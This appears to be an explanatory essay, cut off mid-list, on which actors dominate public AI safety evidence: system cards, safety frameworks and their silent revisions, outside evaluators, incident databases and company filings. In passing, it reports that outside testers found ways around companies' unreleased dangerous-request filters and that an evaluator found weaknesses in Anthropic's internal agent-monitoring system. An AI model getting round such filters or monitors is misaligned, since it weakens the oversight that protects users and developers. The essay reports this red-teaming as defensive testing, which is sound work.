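# Whose views public AI safety sources over-represent, and how to gather the missing evidence

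## What public AI safety sources are and what over-representation means

Public AI safety sources are the documents and records from which people outside AI companies learn what risks AI systems carry and what anyone is doing about them. They include the technical reports that companies publish with new models, surveys of users, court testimony and databases of accidents. Developers, the companies that train and release AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, write part of this material. A body of sources over-represents an actor when the actor's share of the sources is larger than it would be under a stated benchmark. Much of the disagreement about over-representation is about which benchmark to use.

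### Types of source

Eight types of source appear repeatedly in the public record. They differ in who writes them, how much they cost to produce and who they are written for.

| Source | Who writes it | What it takes to produce | Main readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card: a report on a new model's abilities, tests, risks and safeguards | The developer | Access to the model before release, test staff, computing time | Customers, regulators, researchers, reporters |
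| Safety framework: a policy on which dangerous abilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them | The developer | Staff and legal time, and the risk that others hold the company to it | Governments, investors, the public |
| Policy statement | Developers, trade associations, campaign groups, governments | Staff time | Lawmakers and the press |
| Executive interview | A reporter or podcast host, from the executive's words | An hour or so of the executive's time; the host needs access | The general public, investors |
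| Research paper | Researchers at universities, companies and independent institutes | Months of work, often computing time and grant money | Other researchers |
| Incident record: an entry on an event in which an AI system contributed to harm | Editors of an incident database, or people who report to one | Somebody has to notice the harm, connect it with an AI system and document it | Researchers, regulators, developers |
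| Survey | Pollsters, universities, public bodies | A sample of respondents and the fieldwork to reach them | Officials, researchers, the press |
| Testimony | Users, workers and affected people, and sometimes executives | Time, and for a worker possibly the job | Courts, lawmakers, the public |

Getting evidence into the public record takes more effort for some people than for others. A developer about to release a model already has the model, the test results and a staff to write them up. A person who lost a welfare payment through an automated decision first has to find out that a computer program was involved. This difference in effort could tilt the record towards developers even if no editor or researcher preferred them. In *Testimonial Injustice*, the philosopher Miranda Fricker (2007) describes a similar case, a social group whose members tend not to vote although nobody in particular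 stops them. She still counts this as social power, which here works through the structure of a society without any agent behind it.

### Frequency, prominence and influence

An actor can appear often in a body of sources but matter little to its conclusions. Frequency is the number of times the actor appears. Prominence depends on where the actor appears; a headline or abstract is more prominent than the last paragraph or a footnote. Influence is how much the conclusions would change without the actor's evidence.

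The number of sources of a given type can be a poor measure of their influence. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, sorted its 123 cited sources by type and graded most types for trustworthiness. Vendors and platforms published 16 of the sources, or 13%. The review graded this material low, flagged its commercial interest wherever it was cited, and rested no substantive empirical claim on a single source that wasn't peer reviewed unless it added a flag about corroboration. Under those rules, vendors should have less influence on the conclusions than 13% suggests. A source can also have more influence than its count suggests. One study, which takes up a single entry in a list of references, found that the programming assistant GitHub Copilot increased speed on a programming task by 55%, and according to the review, most of the literature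 on AI and programming productivity now cites that figure.

The figure also shows why counting publications can mislead. A hundred articles that repeat one number have a single origin, meaning the actor whose observation or statement the claim comes from. Counting by origin can therefore give quite different shares from counting by publisher.

Michels and colleagues put 21 statements by key figures in a separate class, which they treat as authoritative for what the person said but not for whether it is true. The same distinction applies to system cards. If a card reports that a model refused 99% of dangerous requests, it is the best possible evidence that the developer reported this figure. But the card alone cannot show whether the model refuses as reliably in ordinary use, which depends on how the developer chose the requests and on what users actually type. The gap between reported and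 actual performance is sometimes large. Among the patterns in the programming literature, the reviewers list self-reports that diverge from independent measurement, though their evidence concerns productivity and so gives no error rate for safety claims. The distinction also applies to critics of developers, since a worker's testimony is strong evidence of what she saw and weaker evidence of why it happened.

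### The representation ratio

The representation ratio puts a number on over-representation. It divides an actor's share of a body of sources, *s*, by the share the actor would have under a benchmark, *b*:

*R* = *s* / *b*

A ratio above 1 means over-representation relative to that benchmark, and a ratio below 1 means under-representation. For example, if developers supplied 60 of the 100 documents in a source list and the benchmark were 30%, their ratio would be 0.6 / 0.3 = 2, or twice their benchmark share. With a benchmark of 60%, the same list would give a ratio of 1, meaning developers were represented in proportion to the benchmark.

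Shares add up to 100%, so if one actor is over-represented, others must be under-represented. With the 30% benchmark, everyone other than the developers has 40% of the list against a benchmark of 70%, a ratio of about 0.57. Because no share can exceed 100%, the ratio cannot exceed 1/*b*. This maximum is 3.3 under the 30% benchmark and 1.7 under the 60% benchmark, which makes ratios from different benchmarks hard to compare. The ratio also depends on what the analyst counts. A count of documents measures frequency but not prominence or influence.

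There are at least four possible benchmarks for over-representation. One is that each group's share of the sources should match its share of the people affected by AI systems. This is appealing because it is democratic and draws attention to the people AI harms. But developers' staff are a tiny fraction of those affected, so almost any contribution from them would count as excessive, including a test result that nobody else could have produced.

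Judging representation by relevant knowledge avoids that result. If sources are meant to get the facts right, people who know more about a question should supply more of the answer. But someone has to judge who knows what, and a reader who judges from the existing record will tend to credit knowledge to the people already in it.

Unlike a head count, a benchmark based on stake in the outcome accounts for how much each person stands to gain or lose. Someone whose rent depends on an automated welfare decision has more at stake than someone who asks a chatbot for recipes. But developers also have a great deal at stake, and a large stake gives people reasons both to look closely and to slant what they report.

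Finally, equal voice gives every group the same share. It requires no judgement about knowledge or harm, and it protects small groups, but the result depends on how the analyst draws the groups. For example, if workers are one of four groups, they should have 25% of the voice. Splitting them into office staff and data workers (people paid to label, rate or moderate the material behind AI systems) makes them two of five groups and raises their share to 40%.

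Fricker's argument about credibility bears on all four. She says credibility, unlike wealth or health care, is not a good to divide fairly, because it is not generally in short supply and its proper distribution is obvious: a hearer should match the credibility she gives a speaker to the evidence that the speaker is telling the truth. But space in a report and a reader's time are in short supply, so it makes sense to ask whether attention is shared fairly. A representation ratio is best read as a measure of attention, and it cannot show that anyone deserves more belief. Relevant knowledge therefore seems the most defensible benchmark for factual questions, while the number of people affected and their stakes fit better for questions about which risks to study or accept.

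### How position gives access to knowledge

Using knowledge as the benchmark requires some account of who knows what. Standpoint theory, a family of views with roots in Marxist and feminist thought, holds that a person's position in society opens up some knowledge and closes off other knowledge. Harding (1993), in *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, follows the idea back to Hegel's reflections on master and slave. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

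1. People's daily activities shape what they can understand about themselves and the world, and also set limits to it.
2. In societies with ranks of class, race or gender, people at the top and people at the bottom spend their days differently. Harding's example comes from the sociologist Dorothy Smith. Women who cook, clean and care for bodies free men in ruling groups for abstract work, and the better the women do this, the less the men notice it as work.
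3. Scientific method is fairly good at removing biases that vary between researchers, because a repeat of the experiment by another team exposes them. It has no procedure for finding assumptions that all the researchers share.
4. Most researchers belong to dominant groups, by birth or through their careers, so the assumptions of those groups can enter the results without anyone noticing.
5. Research that starts from the lives of people outside those groups will therefore raise questions that would not otherwise come up, and will give a less partial account of the whole social order, the people at the top included.

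The third premise applies most directly to AI safety. If the people who design safety tests all work at a few similar companies, repeating a test at another of those companies will not reveal an assumption they share.

Harding's conclusion is more modest than critics often assume. She argues that marginalized lives supply the problems and the research agenda, but the solutions may lie elsewhere, for instance in the beliefs and activities of policymakers. The researcher doesn't have to belong to the group in question; Hegel, she points out, was not a slave. Haraway (1988), in *Situated Knowledges*, rejects the "god trick", the pretence of seeing everything from nowhere, and argues that only someone who admits to a particular position can answer for what she claims to see. She rejects relativism just as firmly, because it treats all positions as equally good and so excuses everyone from criticism.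 Her objection is a reason to doubt equal voice as a benchmark for factual questions. Haraway also warns against romanticizing the view from below, which she says is not "innocent" and needs the same critical examination as any other.

The political theorist Susan Hekman objected that standpoint theorists had never shown why research from marginal positions should be more objective. In *Why Standpoint Matters*, Wylie (2003) answers by breaking objectivity down into more ordinary virtues, such as fit with detailed local evidence, breadth of application and explanatory power. No inquiry can maximize all of them at once, but a position can help with some of them on some questions. Her main example is a fictional domestic worker, in a Barbara Neely novel, who solves a murder because her employers talk in front of her as if she were not there. She also holds that a viable standpoint theory cannot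 claim that the oppressed automatically know more. Factory workers in a Mexican border zone, for example, may know exactly how managers extract more work from them but lack the information to explain why the factory moved there from West Virginia.

Later writers disagree about how much weight this leaves for the judgement of disadvantaged people. *Standpoint Epistemology and Epistemic Peerhood* compares them to experts such as doctors or mechanics. Milanovich (2025), in *Distinguishing Situated Knowledge and Standpoint Theory*, stresses that a standpoint involves critical interpretation of marginalized people's beliefs and not careless acceptance. Tilton and Toole argue against habitually deferring to people who are better placed, in the sense of adopting their judgement as one's own for that reason. Someone compiling sources needs only the cautious reading, which is to look for the evidence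 that a person's social position makes available and test it like any other evidence.

*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence that this works for automated systems. The researchers studied a Dutch city's algorithm register, a public list describing the software the municipality uses. They asked eight people from the municipality, civil society organisations and the office of the ombudsman (who mediates between citizens and the city) to map how one listed program worked and who controlled it. The program helps caseworkers decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. The maps helped the researchers identify hazards that they could not have seen from the register alone. One was that citizens might be unable to contest a wrongful decision, although the register did contain information about complaints procedures. The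 study had only eight participants, none of whom took part as a benefit claimant, and the program applies written legal rules, which makes it quite unlike a chatbot. Still, the study shows that an official description can be informative and yet omit hazards that people in other positions help to reveal.

### Testimonial and hermeneutical injustice

People who have knowledge may still fail to get it into the record. Fricker uses the term testimonial injustice for cases in which a hearer's prejudice makes him give a speaker too little credibility. Her central example is the trial of Tom Robinson in Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, where a white jury cannot bring itself to believe a black defendant despite proof that he is innocent. In her view, an honest mistake about someone's expertise does not count, because the wrong comes from the prejudice. So a source list that includes few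 data workers is not in itself a testimonial injustice, since the researcher may have looked for their accounts and found none. It would be one if the researcher had found their accounts and dismissed them because of who wrote them.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice*, hermeneutical injustice happens at an earlier stage, when a gap in a society's shared concepts puts someone at an unfair disadvantage in making sense of an experience. The standard example is Carmita Wood, who left her job at Cornell University in the 1970s because of what people now call sexual harassment. The term was not yet in use, and she could not make the official handling her claim for unemployment benefits understand why she had left. An incident database whose categories come from engineers could cause a similar problem for someone whose harm fits none of them.

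*Abstracted Away* (2026) applies these ideas to AI research itself. It uses the term "testimony abstraction" for stripping a person of their legitimacy to contribute to knowledge. Its evidence is the authors' experience in the field, which can show that this happens but not how often.

### What only developers can see

Developers have a good reply, which rests on the same premise as standpoint theory. If position gives access to knowledge, then the people who build a model hold a privileged position too. Before release, only the developer and those it lets in can observe the model, so first-hand evidence about it has to come from them. If developers had only a small share of a collection of sources on unreleased models, the collection would be missing most of the available evidence, so a large share is justified.

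On some questions, outsiders have to rely on what insiders report. Michels and colleagues describe how Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos in April 2026 to eleven launch partners and about forty other organisations that maintain critical infrastructure, arguing that the model was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to be made generally available. Everyone else knew only what Anthropic and these organisations reported. Third-party evaluation, in which an outside body tests a model, can give more people access, but before release it takes place on terms the developer has agreed to. Outsiders also depend on the developer to learn how it trained a model, which dangerous behaviours its staff saw and fixed along the way, and what happens inside a model whose weights (the numbers that training produces) it does not release.

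Outsiders can, however, study the internals of many major models. Close to half of the 58 major model releases that Michels and colleagues charted between March 2023 and June 2026 came with open weights, which outsiders can download. After release, the developer's remaining special access to those models is mostly to the training data and training history.

The reply does not apply to effects on people. Developers learn only from others, if at all, whether a welfare applicant could appeal, how a moderator slept after a month of viewing violent images, or what a teenager did after closing a chatbot. Developers do hold one important kind of evidence about these effects, the records of what users type, and sometimes nobody else has it at that scale. But these records end when the conversation ends, and they contain nothing from people who are affected by a system but don't use it.

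Fricker describes a family doctor whose patients ask him questions that call for a specialist. He answers as well as he can because they have no one else to ask, and they give him more credibility than his training supports. Readers can easily treat developers the same way, extending the trust developers have earned on how models work to questions about jobs, schools or mental health. Even on how models work, access shows only that developers can know the answer, not that they have published all of it or asked every question an outsider would ask. In terms of the invented example, a benchmark of 60% or more for developers may be fair in a source list about unreleased models, while 30% may be too generous in one about the people those models affect.

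## What developers disclose in system cards and safety frameworks

Developers can observe a model before anyone else, so they can report on it first. They do this mainly in system cards and safety frameworks, but also in research papers and, if they are listed companies, in filings to investors. Developers decide what goes into system cards and safety frameworks, within limits that a few laws have begun to set.

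### From test to citation

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, interviewed ten people from for-profit and non-profit developers about how they test for social effects such as bias, energy use and the treatment of workers. Their answers, together with what other researchers have found in published cards, suggest that a card comes about roughly as follows:

1. The developer chooses the tests. One interviewee explained that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another pointed out that good tests do not exist for most social effects and take a great deal of time to design.
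2. Staff choose which results to publish. One interviewee put the lack of environmental figures down to companies not wanting to "make themselves look bad". Another described bias as something the company currently plays down because of the political climate.
3. The developer settles the wording. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, describe a division of labour in which engineers look after performance, safety staff look after risk and communications staff look after what the public reads. They offer this as an explanation and did not interview anyone about it, but whoever approves the text answers to the developer.
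4. The card usually comes out with the model, before anyone without early access has tested it.
5. Readers start to cite the card. Customers and officials commonly rely on the published results instead of running their own tests, partly because reading a card takes no computing power. An outsider who tests the model later has to compete with a figure that is already in circulation.

A system card may lack a checkable result for a test because nobody ran the test, because the developer didn't publish the result, or because the card mentions the test too vaguely. Readers can recognise a vague mention, but when a card doesn't mention a test at all, they can't tell whether it was never run or its result was withheld.

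*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's disclosures about Claude Mythos Preview, a model it first gave only to selected organisations in April 2026. Before releasing the model, Anthropic published detailed test results and reported a large jump in its ability to carry out cyberattacks. The company also said that its staff had used the model widely in the later stages of its development, and that it had made them four times as productive on average. Only Anthropic could have supplied these facts, but wide internal use could mean many things. Charnock and colleagues want developers to state which tasks staff give to such a model, how long it works without a person steering it, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. If a developer has measured one of these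 but leaves out the figure, readers can't tell that the figure exists.

A result from someone else would be a check on the developer's own. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) assembled about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a standard test, only the developer or only outsiders had published a result, and often it was outsiders. Developers were the only source for 0.8% of the pairings that involved safety tests, compared with 15.1% for tests of agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks. By number of results, developers do not dominate this part of the record, although the collection draws heavily on public leaderboards and may miss figures that appear only in a system card.

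However, developers' figures are harder to check than outsiders'. In the 180 pairings where both had published results, developers gave none of the basic settings that another team would need to repeat the test, such as the maximum length of an answer, and outsiders gave only 16.6% of them.

### What the cards leave out

Reuel, Ghosh and their co-authors also measured how much developers publish about social effects. They collected 186 reports that developers issued with their models and 248 sources that appeared after release, 211 of which came entirely from third parties. Annotators scored each from 0 to 3 on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance between groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial costs, and the labour behind training data and content moderation. A score of 0 meant no evaluation, 1 meant a vague mention, 2 meant a concrete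 result with little about the method, and 3 meant enough detail to understand the result in context. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64.

The way the researchers found their sources probably explains part of that gap. They searched for third-party papers subject by subject and kept only peer-reviewed ones, so each paper was included because it had something to report on the subject. They included developers' reports whether or not those reports mentioned the subject. The developers' low average is therefore more informative on its own than in comparison with the third parties' high one. The scores also measure detail, so a report can score well even if the test it describes is bad.

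Average scores ranged from 1.30 for Google and 1.18 for Meta to 0.74 for OpenAI and 0.51 for Anthropic. On environmental costs, Meta scored 2.75 and Anthropic 0. Environmental reporting fell sharply across the industry after the third quarter of 2023. Companies had published such figures before, so lack of a method cannot easily explain the drop. Meta also reported on bias in detail for its first two Llama models, but only vaguely for its latest release at the time of the study.

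Labour was the subject developers' reports covered least often. Only 8% of the reports, or about 15 of the 186, contained anything about the people who label data and moderate content. Outsiders can fill gaps on bias or hate speech by testing the finished model, but they can't work out from the model how many people labelled its training data, or in which countries. The developer or its contractor holds those records, which is a strong reason to want developers to disclose more about labour. The workers also know things about the job that payroll records don't contain.

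Information missing from a model card may still appear in the documents it links to. In *ES-Trace*, Xu, Wang and Tan (2026) examined 26 models that can write code, all from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, for evidence on 20 aspects of ethical sourcing, including consent, licensing, wages and emissions. A language model scored each document from 0 to 5 on how specific and checkable its evidence was, and its scores exactly matched those of human annotators in about three quarters of cases. For 55% of the model-aspect pairs, the model cards alone contained no evidence. This fell to 34% when the researchers included linked technical papers, dataset descriptions and other documents, and the average score rose from 1.77 to 2.82.

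The model card for OLMo 2 has nothing on emissions, but the linked technical paper gives the energy used in training and an estimate of the carbon released. Leaving out linked documents can even reverse a trend in disclosure. Among large changes between one release and the next, the cards alone showed 14 declines and 7 improvements, while the cards and linked documents together showed 7 declines and 16 improvements.

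Following the links helped much less with social and labour questions. None of the 26 cards mentioned fair wages. After the wider search, 73% of the models still had no evidence on wages, and 85% had none on working conditions. These are freely downloadable models, many of them small, so the percentages do not apply directly to the long system cards of the largest companies. But labour scored near the bottom in both studies, which used different models and scoring rules.

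The broadest measure, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), assesses companies instead of models. It is the third edition of a yearly assessment and scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, of which 34 cover what goes into a model (data, labour, computing power), 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover its distribution, use and effects. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 (given as 40 in the abstract). IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, how people use their models, and the models' economic effects. They published many more test results, but none adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers can't tell how much of a high score comes from a model having been trained on the questions.

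The scores behind the 17-point fall are not directly comparable. The researchers added indicators and made several existing ones stricter, according to the index's website (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell from 74% to 30%, and the researchers had to gather the information on six companies themselves. Still, some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its computing power, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

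Scores on any such index also depend on what its makers decide to ask. Mamirov and colleagues gave 45% of their total score to safety tests and critical risks, and had no category for labour. xAI scored about 80% on their index. Mamirov and colleagues used language models to do the scoring, so their figures deserve less weight than Stanford's, but the difference between xAI's two scores is too large for scoring errors alone to explain. A company can publish a lot about whether its model resists misuse and almost nothing about who labelled the data.

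### Safety frameworks and their revisions

A safety framework contains promises about future models, so a good one should let outsiders tell if the company broke them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The comparison with aviation may be harsh because AI risk management is a young field. But a company that matched the best of the twelve frameworks on every criterion would score 54%, so most companies could do much better by adopting practices that others already use.

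Most developers write that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, or will take them "as appropriate", and it is often unclear who would make the final decision. Several measure risk relative to their competitors, which could let them all lower their standards together. Seven of the twelve developers scored zero on involving internal auditors.

Developers can also change the promises later. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version of twelve developers' frameworks that could still be found, along with the companies' changelogs and announcements explaining the revisions. Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. A change counted as material if it altered how a commitment binds the company, for instance its scope, the threshold that triggers it, or whether the company "must" or "may" act. For each material change, Zhu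 checked whether someone who read only the company's account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

The answer could be yes, no or partly. In the partial cases the account mentioned the general kind of commitment but not what had happened to it. With *M* material changes, of which *S* were silent and *P* partly announced, there are two rates of silent revision:

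strict rate = (*S* + *P*) / *M*

lenient rate = *S* / *M*

Eight of the twelve revisions came with an account of what had changed. Those eight contained 392 material changes, of which 118 were silent and 134 were partly announced. The lenient rate counts only the silent changes and is 30% (118 / 392). The strict rate also counts the partly announced ones and is 64% (252 / 392). One example is in Google DeepMind's framework, which used to define one threshold as AI speeding up research substantially, "e.g. 2x", compared with the rates of 2020 to 2024. The new version dropped the number and referred only to historical rates, while the announcement described the thresholds as "sharpened".

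Across all twelve revisions, 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them into another document or a non-binding section. On the strict measure, companies made 70% of these changes silently, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to hide anything. The people who write changelogs may simply describe the new things they worked on.

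These results warrant some caution because no human other than Zhu coded the changes independently. Anthropic's Claude models did the first round of coding and all the reliability checks, and Anthropic is one of the companies in the study. When two other Claude models recoded a sample of fifty changes, they often differed from the original coding on whether a change was announced or only partly announced. This lowered the strict rate in the sample from 58% to 52% with one model and 55% with the other, but weakening changes remained a clear majority.

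A simple remedy is to publish a redline, a copy of the document with every change marked. Anthropic has done this for five revisions. Zhu checked one of them and found that the redline showed all five material changes, including two that the company's written summaries had missed. But Anthropic published no redline for its largest revision, from version 2.2 to version 3.0, in which 58 of the 86 material changes were silent on the strict measure.

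### What outside evaluators add

Outside evaluators can find problems that a developer's own staff missed. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI have also given government testers in Britain and the United States access to unreleased versions of the filters that block dangerous requests. The testers found ways around the filters, and the companies used the findings to strengthen their safeguards.

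Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, reviewed the state of outside assessment in December 2025 and found that most evaluators could use a model only as an ordinary customer can. A few had early access, and very few could look inside a model or read internal documents. Assessments also usually cover a system at a single point in time, and companies often update their systems without letting outsiders repeat the assessment.

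Control over publication probably matters most for the public record. Evaluators who see non-public information usually work under confidential contracts, and the developer can have a substantial say in the assessment's timing, scope and publication. System cards sometimes mention outside evaluators without naming them, so readers cannot ask them what they found. A favourable outside assessment in a card is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, unless readers know the evaluator was free to publish an unfavourable one.

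Evaluators also depend on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding, so one who publishes harsh findings may not be invited back. Brundage and colleagues point to financial auditing, where firms that earned most of their revenue from a few large clients failed to prevent scandals such as Enron. Several of Brundage's co-authors work for METR and Apollo Research, which both evaluate models, so they know these arrangements first-hand but also stand to gain from wider access.

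The news agency ANI reported that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it as "embedded evaluators", and that OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. By early October the pledges were less than four weeks old, too recent to judge by results. Embedding could give evaluators more time and access. Whether it also changes what the public can read depends on who pays the evaluators and whether they can publish without the company's approval.

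Even with better access, evaluators may miss problems that a moderator or a benefit claimant knows about. According to Brundage and colleagues, outside assessments deal mostly with what models can do and, increasingly, with how they tend to behave, such as whether they deceive people. Evaluators also often share the training and interests of developers' safety staff, so Harding's warning about assumptions that all researchers share could apply to them too.

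### Laws that require publication

Three sets of rules now require developers to document more. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. If they make a material change to it, they must publish the new version and a justification within thirty days. A company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. Developers must also submit a quarterly summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from the models they use internally.

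The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signing it is one way for a company to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Signatories give the EU's AI Office their framework, review it at least once a year, and send each update within five business days with a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires developers to report to the regulator. Some documents produced under these rules go only to officials, so they may never become public.

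Developers write all of these documents, and the publication rules do not require statements from users, data workers or anyone else a model affects. The rules also cover a narrow range of subjects. Brundage and colleagues compared them with four kinds of risk and found that the California and New York laws omit harms that emerge from people's interactions with AI systems, such as emotional dependence or encouragement of self-harm. The EU code partly covers these harms. Users and their families are most likely to notice them.

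These laws can therefore raise developers' share of the record even if everyone else publishes as much as before. In the invented list used earlier, developers supplied 60 of 100 documents. If a law adds 20 developer documents, their share rises to 80 of 120, or 67%, and the representation ratio against a 30% benchmark rises from 2 to 2.2. The laws are still useful, because regulators and critics can compare a company's conduct with its published promises. But a legislature that wants a more balanced record would also have to collect evidence from other people.

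It is also uncertain how much the duties improve the text itself. Zhu found that the strict rate of silent revision was 60% across three revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67% across five afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law made any difference. Zhu attributes the lack of improvement to the fact that a justification gives the reasons for a revision but need not list what changed, so a company can comply and still leave readers to find the weakened commitments themselves. Zhu proposes that the law require a list of every material change and its direction.

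### When the most open developers stand for the industry

Research on disclosure relies on what developers publish, so the companies that publish most supply a large share of the data. Anthropic accounts for 165 (42%) of the 392 material changes behind Zhu's rates of silent revision. An equal split among the six developers in that calculation would give Anthropic 17%, so its representation ratio is about 2.5. xAI made nearly 90 material changes over four revisions but published no account of any of them, so Zhu had nothing to compare the changes with and could not calculate a rate of silent revision for xAI.

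The same thing happens with outside testing. The cases above in which evaluators got unusual access all involved Anthropic or OpenAI. Reuel and colleagues found that third-party evaluations of social effects concentrate on American models, followed by Chinese ones, and that less popular models get far less attention. A statement about how "AI developers" test their models may therefore rest on evidence from two or three companies. Readers could then credit the rest of the industry with precautions that only those companies take, or judge the more transparent companies to be worse than others whose faults outsiders cannot see.

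A reasonable objection to much of the research in this field is that if companies that publish more get more criticism, the sensible response is to publish less. One of Reuel and colleagues' interviewees gave almost this reason for the silence on environmental impacts. The falling share of companies willing to send reports to the Stanford index also fits the objection, although companies were also asked for more than before, and nobody has shown that criticism drove them away. Reuel and colleagues warn that drawing attention to gaps could lead to superficial compliance, and they suggest legal protection for companies that report problems in good faith.

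The objection is strongest against studies that count the faults in published documents, since a company that publishes nothing has no faults to count. It has less force against the Stanford index, where companies lose points for missing information and xAI came at the bottom with 14. Five of the companies that Wan and colleagues scored (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and all five ranked in the middle. The researchers suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. If they are right, taking points off for missing information protects the companies that disclose and puts some pressure on those that don't.

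## Who reports AI incidents and which harms company filings mention

System cards usually come out with the model, so they can't cover most of the incidents that follow its release. The public learns about them mainly from journalists, courts, regulators and the people harmed, and three databases collect these accounts. The Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. The third, the AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies), is independent of government and industry. It began in 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI, according to *AIAAIC Repository*, its entry in an OECD catalogue of AI tools.

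Companies listed on American stock exchanges also describe AI risks in their filings to investors. Comparing these filings with the databases shows which kinds of harm companies mention.

### How an event enters a database

After someone notices a harm and connects it to an AI system, a journalist or a member of the public has to write it up, and an editor or a program has to accept the account. Each step leaves out some people's experiences.

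Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, expect harms to be under-represented if they occur inside private organisations, look like ordinary administration, or affect marginalised groups. For example, a job applicant turned down by a screening program may see only a rejection letter.

The first entries in the AI Incident Database came from Google searches, in which the compilers opened promising links from the first three pages of results. Anyone can now submit a case, but it must be based on a source that others can read. Editors prefer official documents such as court filings, followed by independent journalism, and use a first-hand social media post only when there is no other direct evidence. Someone in a country without a free press, or whose local newspaper is in a language the editors don't search, may therefore have nothing to submit.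 Atherton and McGregor expect wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reports to be over-represented.

Submitting a case can also carry a personal risk. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve systems for reporting problems with AI and found that only three accept anonymous reports. The AI Incident Database is one of the three. The AIAAIC Repository does not accept anonymous reports, which could deter an employee from reporting an employer there.

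Editors of the AI Incident Database then put five questions to each case:

1. Did a specific event take place?
2. Can the editor identify an AI system?
3. Did the system help to cause the event?
4. Did the event cause harm, or nearly cause it, beyond ordinary inconvenience?
5. Does at least one source support the essential facts?

These rules keep speculation and routine outages out of the collection. They also make harms that are visible only in statistics less likely to count as incidents. If a study finds that a lending program treats two groups differently but cannot identify particular decisions, the editors file the finding as an "issue" rather than an incident.

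The OECD's monitor uses software to find and describe incidents reported in the news. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial service processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups articles about the same event. The monitor retrieves events tagged with concepts such as machine learning or facial recognition, so it could miss an article that mentions only "the computer". Two OpenAI language models then identify which events are incidents or hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident). About 1% to 3% of the events qualify. Another model writes the summary and lists the affected groups using only three articles, which the monitor selects by each outlet's rank in its own country. The record can therefore omit a group mentioned only in a small local paper, even when it includes the event. The OECD is developing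 a way for people to submit incidents directly.

Journalists are a valuable source because they don't work for the companies they write about, but they don't cover all harms equally. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to sort English-language articles from six countries by type of risk. The outlets emphasised social, economic and environmental risks and gave less attention to risks from how people interact with AI systems, such as relying on them too much. Israeli and Indian outlets devoted a smaller share of their articles to social, economic and environmental risks than outlets in the other four countries did. In the United States, right-leaning outlets wrote most about malicious use, and left-leaning ones about social, economic and environmental risks.

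There is strong evidence that these databases are incomplete, but nobody knows by how much because no count of all incidents exists. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, thinks the incidents that reach the media are probably a small fraction of the total. The OECD has sorted media-reported incidents into 14 themes and tracked each theme's share of coverage, but these trends are also hard to interpret, because a falling share could mean that a harm has become rarer or that reporters have lost interest in it.

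### Matching incidents with filings

American law requires companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to disclose their material risks, and a company can be liable for misstatements. A risk is financially material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important when deciding whether to buy, sell or hold the company's shares. Under the broader standard of impact materiality, companies also disclose risks to the people their activities affect, even if those risks never cost the company anything. Double materiality requires companies to disclose both kinds of risk.

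People who think financial materiality is enough argue that harms to others eventually come back to the company as fines, lawsuits or lost revenue. If they are right, filings should cover most serious harms. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, tested this for AI in four steps:

1. They combined the three databases and merged duplicates, which left 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026.
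2. They collected 18,229 filings by 328 companies that had provided or deployed an AI system involved in at least one incident.
3. A language model assigned each incident one of 24 risk types, such as discrimination or security vulnerabilities. It did the same for each passage about AI in the risk sections of annual and quarterly filings.
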